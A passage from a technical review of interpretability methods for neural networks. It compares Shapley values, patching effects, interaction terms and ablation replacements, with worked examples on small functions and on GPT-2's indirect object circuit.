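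With those values fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) had used the same property to trace a path through several attention heads as a single vector, which they get by multiplying the heads' matrices together. In an attribution graph, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = (activation of s) · w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths between the two, through attention heads and along the residual stream. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. In a plain sum, a part contributes the same amount whenever it joins, so noising, denoising and the Shapley value all agree. The method reaches this agreement by taking the interactions out of the model under study, where the Shapley value would divide them.

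Some interaction remains at the features, because each one switches on only when its input passes a threshold. As with the idealised neuron in the first section, two incoming edges look the same in the graph whether the feature needs both or only one.

The larger omission is attention. The graph shows what a head carried from one position to another, but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give a simple example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. A text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, in which the heads picked out that word because of what came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options,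 but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

The substitute may also work differently from the original. Without prompt-specific corrections, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by altering features in the original model. The graphs predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

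Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the gap in attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two factors, one from the position that attends (the query) and one from the position it might attend to (the key). If each factor is a sum of features, multiplying out gives

attention score = Σ over i, j of (query feature i)ᵀ W (key feature j), plus terms for biases and errors

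where W is a matrix that belongs to the head. Credit now goes to pairs of features. Like the gate in the earlier table, each term vanishes if either member is missing, and the method makes no attempt to split it between them.

In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads for this, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending, a kind of redundancy that single-component patching misses.

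The number of possible chains of heads between two features multiplies with every layer that separates them. To find out which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues therefore placed features at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. As a result, the steps through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and credits for those steps may hold only for the prompt in question. The method also does not account for the softmax, which makes positions compete. A full explanation of why a head attended to "Sally" would include why it did not attend to the other words. The method computes the scores at those other positions, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand.

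## The fourth view: report the interaction instead of dividing it

If a pair of attention features is credited jointly, no rule is needed for dividing the credit between them. Some researchers want to treat heads and other components the same way. They would report how a component's effect changes with the state of the others, because this information can be completely lost in a single number.

Suppose the score is (A OR B) + (A AND C). Switching on A adds 1 if B and C are both off, 0 if only B is on, 2 if only C is on, and 1 if both are on. A's Shapley value is 1, because its redundancy with B and its synergy with C cancel. A part that adds 1 in every context also has a Shapley value of 1, although it behaves differently.

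Scores for pairs have the same weakness. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair in a three-player majority vote a score of 0 because it averages two opposite interactions. A pair's interaction is +1 when the third player is absent, because a majority then requires both of them, and −1 when the third is present, because either one is then enough.

### Minimum, standalone and maximum gain

Aghilar and colleagues replace the single number with three. Let L(C) be the model's loss when the parts in C keep their real values and random values replace the rest. The gain from part i in context C is the amount by which adding i lowers the loss:

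g(i | C) = L(C) − L(C ∪ i)

They compute this gain in every context that excludes i, and derive three scores from the results:

uniqueness U = minimum over C of g(i | C)

redundancy R = g(i | ∅) − U

synergy S = (maximum over C of g(i | C)) − g(i | ∅)

Uniqueness is what the part adds in its least favourable context. Redundancy is how much of its standalone gain can disappear when others are present, and synergy is how much the others can add to that gain. The three scores sum to the maximum gain. For the small functions of the first section, with gains measured as rises in the score, each part has this profile:

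| Function | Gain alone | Gain with the other part on | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

AND and OR now have different profiles, and the negative uniqueness in XOR shows that the part does harm in some context. With only two parts, the two gains are the denoising and noising effects of the previous section, so the profile adds nothing new. It becomes more useful with three or more parts, where redundancy and synergy can both be positive, as they are for part A of the opening example (U = 0, R = 1 and S = 1).

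Aghilar and colleagues compute a pair's interaction in every context. They keep the largest positive value as the pair's synergy and the size of the most negative value as its redundancy. Each pair in the majority vote then has a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1, whereas its Shapley interaction index was 0.

The profile comes from *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2024). Its method, Hi-Fi, fits a new regression model for each set of input features and measures how much adding a feature reduces the prediction error. In one test, the target included the product of two independent inputs. Neither input reduced the error alone, and Hi-Fi correctly classified both as purely synergistic. Hi-Fi also found synergy between two correlated inputs that were linearly related to the target, which would vanish if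 the inputs were independent. The profile therefore does not distinguish an interaction in the target's formula from a dependence among the inputs.

Fitting a new model to each set of features shows what a model could learn from that set. Aghilar and colleagues instead keep the trained model fixed and replace the missing features. This shows what that particular model uses, which is the kind of evidence required for a claim about a circuit.

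### The three-way XOR

The main argument against pair scores is a small theorem. Take three independent random bits and a model that outputs their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If one or more bits are missing and each is replaced by a fair coin flip, the output is right half the time, whatever the other bits are. The squared error is 0 for a right output and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is 1/2. With all three bits present, the loss is 0.

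The reduction in loss is therefore 1/2 when all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise, which is half of a three-way AND. An input's gain is 1/2 when both other inputs are present and 0 in every other context. Each input has the profile U = 0, R = 0, S = 1/2. The interaction term is 1/2 for the trio and 0 for every single input and pair.

The interaction indices give these scores to the same game:

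| Index | Maximum order | Each pair | Trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | not needed | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | two | 1/6 | none |
| Faith-Shap | two | 1/4 | none |
| n-Shapley values | two | 1/4 | none |
| Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap or n-Shapley values | three | 0 | 1/2 |

Aghilar and colleagues apply the indices to the model's output instead of its loss. The average output also stays at 1/2 until all three inputs are present and then moves to 0 or 1. The scores have the same sizes as in the table, but their signs depend on the parity.

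The theorem states that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair 0, while the Shapley interaction index and its relatives give ±1/4. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap erase the interaction, and that the other indices misreport it as an effect of pairs. Their criticism of the other indices is fair, since no pair has any effect without the third input. Their criticism of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap applies only if you look at pair scores alone. Those indices give pairs 0 when the maximum order is three or more, and at those orders the trio's own score contains the whole interaction.

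### Tests on synthetic data

Aghilar and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic tables, five times for each table. One table was the three-way XOR with an irrelevant fourth input. They divided the summed sizes of their own uniqueness, synergy and redundancy scores by the size of each index's pair score. On the XOR table, the ratio was about 320 for Shapley-Taylor and 411 or 412 for the other four indices. On a second table, which mixed an XOR with an AND, the ratios were between 103 and 111.

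These ratios are hard to reconcile with the theorem. The method gives an XOR pair a synergy of 1/2 and the Shapley interaction index gives it ±1/4, so the ratio should be 2. A ratio of 411 means that the measured pair scores were close to zero, perhaps because positive and negative scores from different inputs cancelled in an average. Dividing by such small scores inflates the ratio, so it does not measure how much better the profile is.

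*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, avoids this problem. It ablates attention heads and selected MLP units separately and together, then subtracts the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect. The largest ratio of this difference to the sum was 0.678, but the sum in that case was only 0.18, so the study bases its conclusion on the raw difference. The clearest difference was −1.806, in AlphaMed-8B, which the study calls redundancy. If the effects are losses in performance, the convention used here makes it synergy, as in a chain where losing any one link ruins the result.

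A third table tested Aghilar and colleagues' profile more directly. It had eight inputs: a redundant pair, a pair and a trio that worked only together, and one input that worked independently. They correlated the scores from the trained networks with these known roles:

| Score | Average correlation with the known roles |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness of each input | 0.98 |
| Synergy of each input | 0.85 |
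| Synergy of each pair | 0.91 |
| Redundancy of each input | 0.19 |
| Redundancy of each pair | 0.26 |

The method recovers uniqueness and synergy well but mostly fails to recover redundancy, a serious gap for a method meant to separate all three. One possible reason is that the known roles describe the data, but the scores describe the network, which may learn to use only one of two redundant inputs.

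### Limits of the three-part profile

Aghilar and colleagues say that their theorem concerns one example and is "not a universal impossibility statement". The same problem arises whenever all the interaction is among groups of three or more. But many functions also have interactions between pairs, which pair scores can show.

The profile loses information too. In a two-way XOR with random replacement, the loss is 1/2 until both inputs are present, so each input again has the profile (0, 0, 1/2). So the profile can't show whether an input needs one partner or two, although the interaction terms can. The profile is also (0, 0, 1) for each player in both a majority vote and a three-way AND, even though removing one player from the full group changes nothing in the vote and makes the AND fail. The pair scores distinguish these two cases.

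These failures come from using the minimum and maximum. An extreme value may come from a context that rarely matters, and it doesn't show what happens in the others. Extremes are also hard to find by sampling. If the sample misses the least favourable context, the estimate of uniqueness is too high and the estimate of redundancy is too low. If it misses the most favourable one, the estimate of synergy is too low.

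Squared loss can add interactions that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model correctly outputs the sum of two inputs, and missing inputs are replaced by values with mean 0 and variance 1. At the input (1, 1), the loss is 6 with both inputs missing, 2 with one missing and 0 with neither missing. Restoring the first input reduces the loss by 4, but restoring the second reduces it by only 2 more, so the inputs appear partly redundant. At (1, −1), the losses are 2, 2 and 0. Restoring one input doesn't reduce the loss, but restoring both does, so the inputs appear purely synergistic.

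A similar ambiguity affects partial information decomposition, which splits the information that several sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. With two sources, there are four unknown amounts, since each source has its own unique part, but only three measurements: the information from each source and from both together. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, show that these measurements determine redundancy minus synergy, but not either amount separately. For an AND of two random bits, each input carries 0.311 bits of information about the output, and both together carry 0.811. If no part can be negative, redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, with synergy always 0.189 bits higher.

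The information version of Hi-Fi always gives the smallest possible redundancy and synergy. With two sources, these are the positive and negative parts of one signed number, so redundancy and synergy can cancel when both are present. Suppose both sources contain the same random bit, and each also contains a private one. The target consists of the shared bit and the XOR of the private bits. Each source carries 1 bit about the target and together they carry 2, exactly as they would if the target were a copy of two independent bits, one from each source. Hi-Fi gives one unique bit per source in both cases. For the XOR target, every other measure that Van Santen and colleagues compared gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Their own alternative separates the two cases by measuring how much of the joint distribution the relations between pairs of variables leave unexplained.

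### Removing a chosen set first

A researcher may want to know only which components take over when a particular set fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) answers this by measuring each component's ablation effect twice, once with the set present and once with it removed.

Call the chosen set P. Let z₀ be the intact model's logits, and let z(M) be the logits after ablating the components in M. For a component u outside P,

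effect in the intact model: δ(u) = z₀ − z(u)

effect after removing P: δ(u | P) = z(P) − z(P ∪ u)

score of u = size of δ(u | P) − size of δ(u)

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Gong and colleagues average this variance over prompts and positions. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it rightly has size zero. Computing the measure doesn't require the right answer. A high score means that u matters more once P is gone, as one would expect of a backup.

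#### Why the intact model is not enough

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can miss a backup completely. Let q be 1 while P is present and 0 after its removal. Let b be the activation of a backup and n that of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1 unless ablated. The logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

where w is the logit change that produces the behaviour. The irrelevant activation n does not appear in the formula.

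While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, and both activations are 1. Any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single ablation effect must therefore be the same for b and n. Removing P sets q to 0, and the bracket then equals b. Ablating b now removes w, while ablating n still changes nothing.

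The bracket is an OR of P and b, so the result formalises the familiar problem of redundancy. The result doesn't apply to denoising, because restoring b while P stays corrupted would reveal b's effect.

#### What the change in effect contains

The second result identifies what the extra measurement adds. Let D(M) = z₀ − z(M) be the total effect of ablating a set M, and let I(T) be the interaction terms of these effects. D(M) is the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of M. The conditional effect δ(u | P) equals D(P ∪ u) − D(P). Every term without u appears in both sums and cancels, so only terms that contain u remain. Subtracting u's own effect, I(u) = δ(u), leaves

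δ(u | P) − δ(u) = Σ over non-empty R ⊆ P of I(R ∪ u)

The change in effect is therefore the sum of all interactions, of every order, between u and members of P. In the earlier example of three interchangeable copies, only the three-way term is nonzero, so a search through pairs would find nothing. The conditional effect of the third copy when P contains the other two does include that term, and it equals the full score.

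This takes two ablation runs per candidate, plus two runs shared by all candidates. Gong and colleagues scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 48 prompts in about six seconds, and all 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in six minutes. Testing every candidate against each member of P separately would need more runs and would still miss interactions among three or more components.

However, the terms in the sum can cancel. Suppose the score is p OR (b AND q), so b backs up p but needs q to work. If P is {p}, ablating b after p lowers the score by 1, and b is easy to find. If P is {p, q}, the score is already 0 before b is ablated, and b appears irrelevant because its interaction with p (+1) and its three-way term (−1) cancel. The final score can also hide changes because it compares only the sizes of effects. A head that pushes against the right answer in the intact model and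 equally hard towards it after P is removed gets 0.

The analyst therefore has to supply a well-chosen P. When Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers, the method ranked the known backups in the indirect object circuit above most other heads, but they had to know the name movers in advance.

They also tested whether the score predicts which heads repair other behaviours. In twelve cases covering four mechanisms, they ablated a set of heads, then held each remaining head at its intact output and measured how much further performance fell. The scores correlated positively with this measure in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score is evidently better at finding the backups of a well-understood set than at predicting repair in general.

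### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the interaction between a component and its bypass to check conclusions from ordinary patching. Ranking components by their denoising effects alone misses those that work only when others are active, while ranking by noising effects misses those with backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report the interaction, because it shows when a component's measured importance depends on the rest of the model.

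Proponents of this view compare it to epidemiology, where researchers often study interactions for their own sake. In one study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, alcohol appeared to raise the risk among younger people and lower it among older ones. Averaging over all ages would hide this difference, which is the most useful finding.

In a network, the sign of the interaction can suggest a component's role when read together with the denoising effect:

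- A positive denoising effect with a negative interaction suggests that other components can do the same work.
- A denoising effect near zero with a positive interaction suggests that the component needs others to be active.
- A negative denoising effect with a positive interaction suggests that the component does harm, but less of it when the rest of the model is working normally.

Heads with the same role in the indirect object circuit mostly follow the same pattern. But each head's interaction is with the bypass as a whole, so its sign does not show which part of the bypass is involved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found groups of heads whose interactions had the same sign for different reasons, and they had to ablate pairs of heads to distinguish those reasons.

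A small interaction doesn't reliably identify cases where a conclusion is safe without a search through combinations, though they also suggest that it does. Suppose three heads in one layer take a majority vote, and the corrupted prompt switches all of them off. Restoring one head in the corrupted run doesn't change the outcome, and neither does corrupting one head in the clean run. Both effects and the interaction are zero, yet each head decides the outcome when exactly one of the others is on. A zero interaction is therefore only weak evidence that a component's importance doesn't depend on context, although a large one is good evidence that it does.

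### The reply from the dividing views

Those who prefer to divide credit can accept most of these examples and still object that a complete account is too long to use for someone who needs a ranking to decide which heads to inspect or prune. The number of interaction terms, 2ⁿ for n components, doubles with each added component, and a full partial information decomposition grows even faster. Van Santen and colleagues count 18 parts for three sources, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six.

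Researchers who set out to measure synergy often end up ranking individual components anyway. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study that recorded the size of each attention head's output token by token. A full decomposition over all heads was intractable, so the study measured redundancy and synergy for each pair of heads and combined the results into one rank per head. The study's claims about synergy therefore apply only to pairs.

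The three-part profile is much shorter than a full table, but it lacks properties that make Shapley values convenient. The maximum gains don't add up to the total. In an AND, for example, each part has a maximum gain of 1, but the total is also 1. Minima and maxima aren't linear either, so the profile for a logit difference is not the difference between the profiles for the two logits. Computing the exact profile still requires a score for every coalition, so it takes as many runs as the full table.

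A reasonable compromise is to rank all the components first and then measure every combination of the top few. Ten components need only 1,024 coalition scores per prompt. The ranking has to pick up redundant components. A dormant backup has no effect when ablated alone, so a ranking based on single ablations would leave it off the shortlist. Shapley values work well here because they put both parts of an OR on the list, although they don't show that the parts are redundant.

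## Whether the choice of replacement decides the answer

Every coalition score depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the absent components, and so does any Shapley value, patching effect or interaction term computed from those scores. The choice of replacement can matter more than the choice of method.

### Three meanings of "absent"

Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to fill in the missing inputs of a function:

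- Baseline replacement uses a fixed value, the same every time.
- Marginal replacement draws the missing values from their usual distribution, ignores the inputs that remain, and averages the output.
- Conditional replacement draws them from the distribution they have given the values of the remaining inputs, and averages the output.

Suppose the score is 2a + ab, where a and b are the activations of components A and B. Across many prompts, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. On the prompt of interest, both equal 1, so the intact score is 3.

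| Replacement | Neither kept | A kept | B kept | Both kept | Interaction | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | +1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | +1.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3 | −1.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Switching from a baseline of 0 to conditional replacement changes the interaction from synergy to redundancy, even though the function and the prompt stay the same. Under conditional replacement, whichever activation joins second adds little, because the first already largely predicts it. The method of assigning credit matters less here than the choice of replacement. With a baseline of 0, A gets 2 if it joins first, 3 if it joins last, and 2.5 as its Shapley value. With conditional replacement, A gets only 0.6 if it joins last.

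The marginal row also depends on taking both values from the same random prompt when both components are absent. The values therefore stay correlated, and their product averages 0.8. If the experimenter drew them from separate prompts, the product would average 0 and the row would match the first one.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional replacement give the same results when the inputs are independent. If the function is also linear in each input separately, baseline replacement at the mean gives those results too. The researchers tested a model with four inputs, one of which had no effect on the target. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, conditional replacement gave each input, including the irrelevant one, about equally high credit when it was added first. Each received little credit when added last, because the other three already predicted it.

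Zero, mean and fitted-constant ablation are all baseline replacements, and resampling from a random prompt is a marginal replacement. Full conditional replacement makes little sense inside a network because all the components process the same prompt, so the activity of the remaining components often determines the missing activation. When it does, the replacement equals the original, and removing the component changes nothing. In practice, experimenters condition on less information. Wang and colleagues, for example, used averages conditioned only on a sentence's grammar.

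### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that the usual replacements do two kinds of damage at once. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from false information in the replacement, which can cause later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They want a measure of importance to capture deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

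Suppose a head outputs +1 or −1, equally often, to indicate which of two names is correct, and later layers turn this into a logit difference of 3 in favour of that name. Replacing the signal with its mean of 0 makes the two names equally likely, which gives a log loss of 0.69. Replacing it with the signal from a random prompt makes the model confidently right half the time and confidently wrong the other half, so the average loss is 1.55. Both replacements remove the head's information, so the extra 0.86 comes from spoofing. If the measure is instead the average logit difference in favour of the correct name, both replacements reduce it by 3, while a corrupted prompt that always reverses the signal reduces it by 6.

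Their solution, which they call optimal ablation, is the fitted-constant ablation of the first section. The constant is

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over prompts x

Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw, and the average damage from a random draw is an average of the damage from individual constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

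They compared the methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. For the median head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. They therefore attribute most of the damage measured by those three older methods to spoofing. They consider replacement from a matched prompt with new names the best of the older methods when it is available. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with that method, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

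However, a component can matter without carrying information about the prompt. If a head adds the same helpful vector every time, optimal ablation inserts that vector and measures no drop in performance, while zero ablation measures the head's whole contribution. Optimal ablation is also awkward for coalition scores, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated. Li and Janson say that fitting new constants for every candidate circuit would be intractable, which rules out ACDC and EAP for circuit search under this measure.

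The fitted constants may also account for some of a circuit's measured performance. With 1,000 edges kept on the indirect object task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under matched prompts, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. Li and Janson take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than researchers had thought. They also report that under optimal ablation, the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand came closer to the best circuit of the same size, which had only 29% less loss. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-found one had about 85% less loss than it did. This could mean that optimal ablation gives a good circuit a low loss when the other methods don't, or that well-fitted constants make the choice of edges less important.

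### What changes in trained models

The replacement seems to matter most when researchers keep a circuit and ablate everything else. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested this in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, using the same circuits throughout and changing only the replacement.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit removed: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
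| Only the circuit kept: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Much of what the model writes at a given position lowers the logit of the token it goes on to predict. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes these negative contributions, which can raise that logit above its normal value. The 33% figure is therefore partly due to removing them.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives another example of the problem. It measured how much accuracy a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept when all but a selected group of heads were zeroed. On several languages, the model kept the most accuracy when the active heads were a comparison group labelled "near-zero". But removing that group did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit.

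A finding can also disappear under a different replacement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits appeared to work slightly better on the range of inputs used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, but not in any model under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. The study concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than real specialisation. The mean-ablation result supports this less strongly in the larger models, where the circuits' shared core had almost no accuracy to begin with.

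Other results hardly depend on the replacement. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the relevant heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or an activation chosen for that prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions between all six pairs of the first four MLP layers on the Greater-Than task. Switching from mean to resample ablation didn't change the sign of any interaction or move its value by more than 0.05. However, both replacements came from the same corrupted prompts, so this was a fairly weak test.

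In a comparison by Gong and colleagues, the method mattered more than the replacement. They ranked heads in GPT-2 small and measured how often a known backup ranked above another head, where 0.5 is chance. Rankings based on single ablations scored between 0.603 and 0.753 across four replacements. Their conditional method, which removes the name movers first, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the same four.

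### Activations outside the normal range

Spoofing can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that an intervention can easily create an activation that the model would never produce. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though both source points are in it. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that patching coordinates in this way eventually produces activations outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes.

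Such a departure is harmless if the direction in which the activation moved has no effect on later layers, but harmful, or "pernicious" in Grant and colleagues' term, if it switches on a pathway that normal inputs never use. They stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the model's output can still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on during an intervention. Turning them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Checking whether patched activations were far from normal ones failed to identify these wrong-mechanism successes. On a task about choosing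 "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking them out, where 0.5 is chance. Scores below chance mean that the patched activations in these cases tended to be closer to normal than those in genuine successes.

Liu and Chen had more success with neurons further downstream. They forced these neurons back into the range they have on normal prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

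In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in one Qwen2.5-7B setting, but the experimenters had trained that intervention to succeed without using the directions that normally carry the answer. This suggests that ordinary patching seldom succeeds through out-of-range neurons, though the test could miss abnormal combinations of activations that are each within range.

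### Close and distant prompt pairs

When the replacement comes from a corrupted prompt, the experimenter still has to choose that prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads twice, by noising effect and by denoising effect, then measured how well the rankings agreed.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
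| Indirect object | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two indirect object rows for GPT-2 small differ only in the corrupted prompt, so that change causes the drop from 0.919 to 0.509. When the two prompts in a pair are close, the head and its bypass change very little, so the curvature bound in the third view keeps their interaction small and the two rankings agree.

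That agreement can be misleading, because with the two names swapped, the rankings agree partly because both miss the induction heads. The corrupted prompt still repeats a name, so a head that detects repetition does much the same on both prompts and patching it changes little. All four induction heads fall outside the top 26. Using three new names instead removes the repetition, and one of those heads, 5.5, then has the second-largest noising effect of all 144 heads.

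Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with narrow changes to the prompt, because these show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend using a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to compute. A circuit found and tested only by swapping names could pass without anyone learning how the model detects the repeated name.

### Whether some replacement is right

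*MIB* argues that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces one name with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. On this view, a head can receive different credit under different replacements without any of the values being wrong.

Li and Janson argue that asking how important a component is already determines which replacement to use, namely the one that removes the component's information and does as little other harm as possible. This is a strong argument against zero ablation, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Li and Janson's criterion also gives researchers a standard when no matched prompt exists, which is often the case outside simple tasks.

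Low loss doesn't reliably indicate a good explanation, though. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, activation patching made good scores easier to reach than mean ablation did, but gave less satisfying circuits. *MIB* compared circuits that EAP found using each of three replacements, and scored them all using corrupted prompts. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the circuits found with corrupted prompts were much closer to the full model's behaviour, at a distance of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for fitted constants. The designers expected this, because the search and the test used the same replacement. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, corrupted prompts did worst. They scored 0.73 at identifying the true edges, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for fitted constants.

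The first position fits this evidence better, but some replacements are still poorly suited to the researcher's question, and using two can reveal this. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how often two symbols appear. A set of heads had to do well on two tests: zeroing the heads had to remove the effect of the counts, and inserting their average outputs from prompts with the opposite counts had to reproduce it. Zeroing alone might only show that the model had broken down, while inserting outputs alone might succeed even if other heads could keep the effect going. On one arrangement of the symbols, a single head passed both tests, with scores of 0.91 and 0.97 out of 1. On another, twelve heads reached only 0.66 and 0.76.

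Optimal ablation can't settle the question for head 5.5 either. Every prompt in the indirect object task repeats a name, so a head that signals only that a repetition has occurred produces nearly the same output on all of them. A constant fitted to those prompts would reproduce that output, and the head would get almost no credit. That is correct if the question is how the model distinguishes these prompts from one another. But a study of how the model recognises a repeated name needs a replacement taken from prompts that don't repeat one.

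## How the methods behave when interactions are strong

Two researchers who use the same replacement and record the same coalition scores can still rank components differently if they summarise the scores with different methods. Small functions show which cases each method fails to distinguish. The indirect object circuit, which three research teams measured in 2026, contains heads that resemble several of these functions.

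### One table worked by hand

Take an AND of two parts, A and B, and let a fair coin decide whether each is on. Only one of the four equally likely settings scores 1, so the mean score is 1/4 and the variance is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16. The measures for A all follow from the same four scores:

- Denoising switches A on while B is off. The score stays at 0, so the effect is 0.
- Noising switches A off while B is on. The score falls from 1 to 0, so the effect is 1.
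- The Shapley value is the mean of those two effects, 1/2.
- The first-order Sobol index compares the average score with A on (1/2) and with A off (0). Two equally likely values that far apart have a variance of 1/16, which is 1/3 of the total.
- The total Sobol index uses A's marginal effect, which is 1 when B is on and 0 when B is off. A quarter of its mean square is 1/8, which is 2/3 of the total.
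- The interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

A three-way AND scores 1 in one setting out of eight, so its variance is 1/8 − 1/64 = 7/64. Written as a weighted sum of products of the ±1 switches, it has a coefficient of 1/8 on every product. Each of the seven non-empty groups of parts therefore contributes a variance of 1/64, or 1/7 of the total. A part belongs to four of those groups (itself alone, two pairs and the trio), so its total index is 4/7.

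The parts of each function below are interchangeable, so one number per measure covers them all.

| Function | Denoising | Noising | Shapley value | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol | Interaction terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Three-way AND | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 4/7 | pairs 0, trio +1 |
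| Three-way OR | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 4/7 | pairs −1, trio +1 |
| Majority of three | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | pairs +1, trio −2 |

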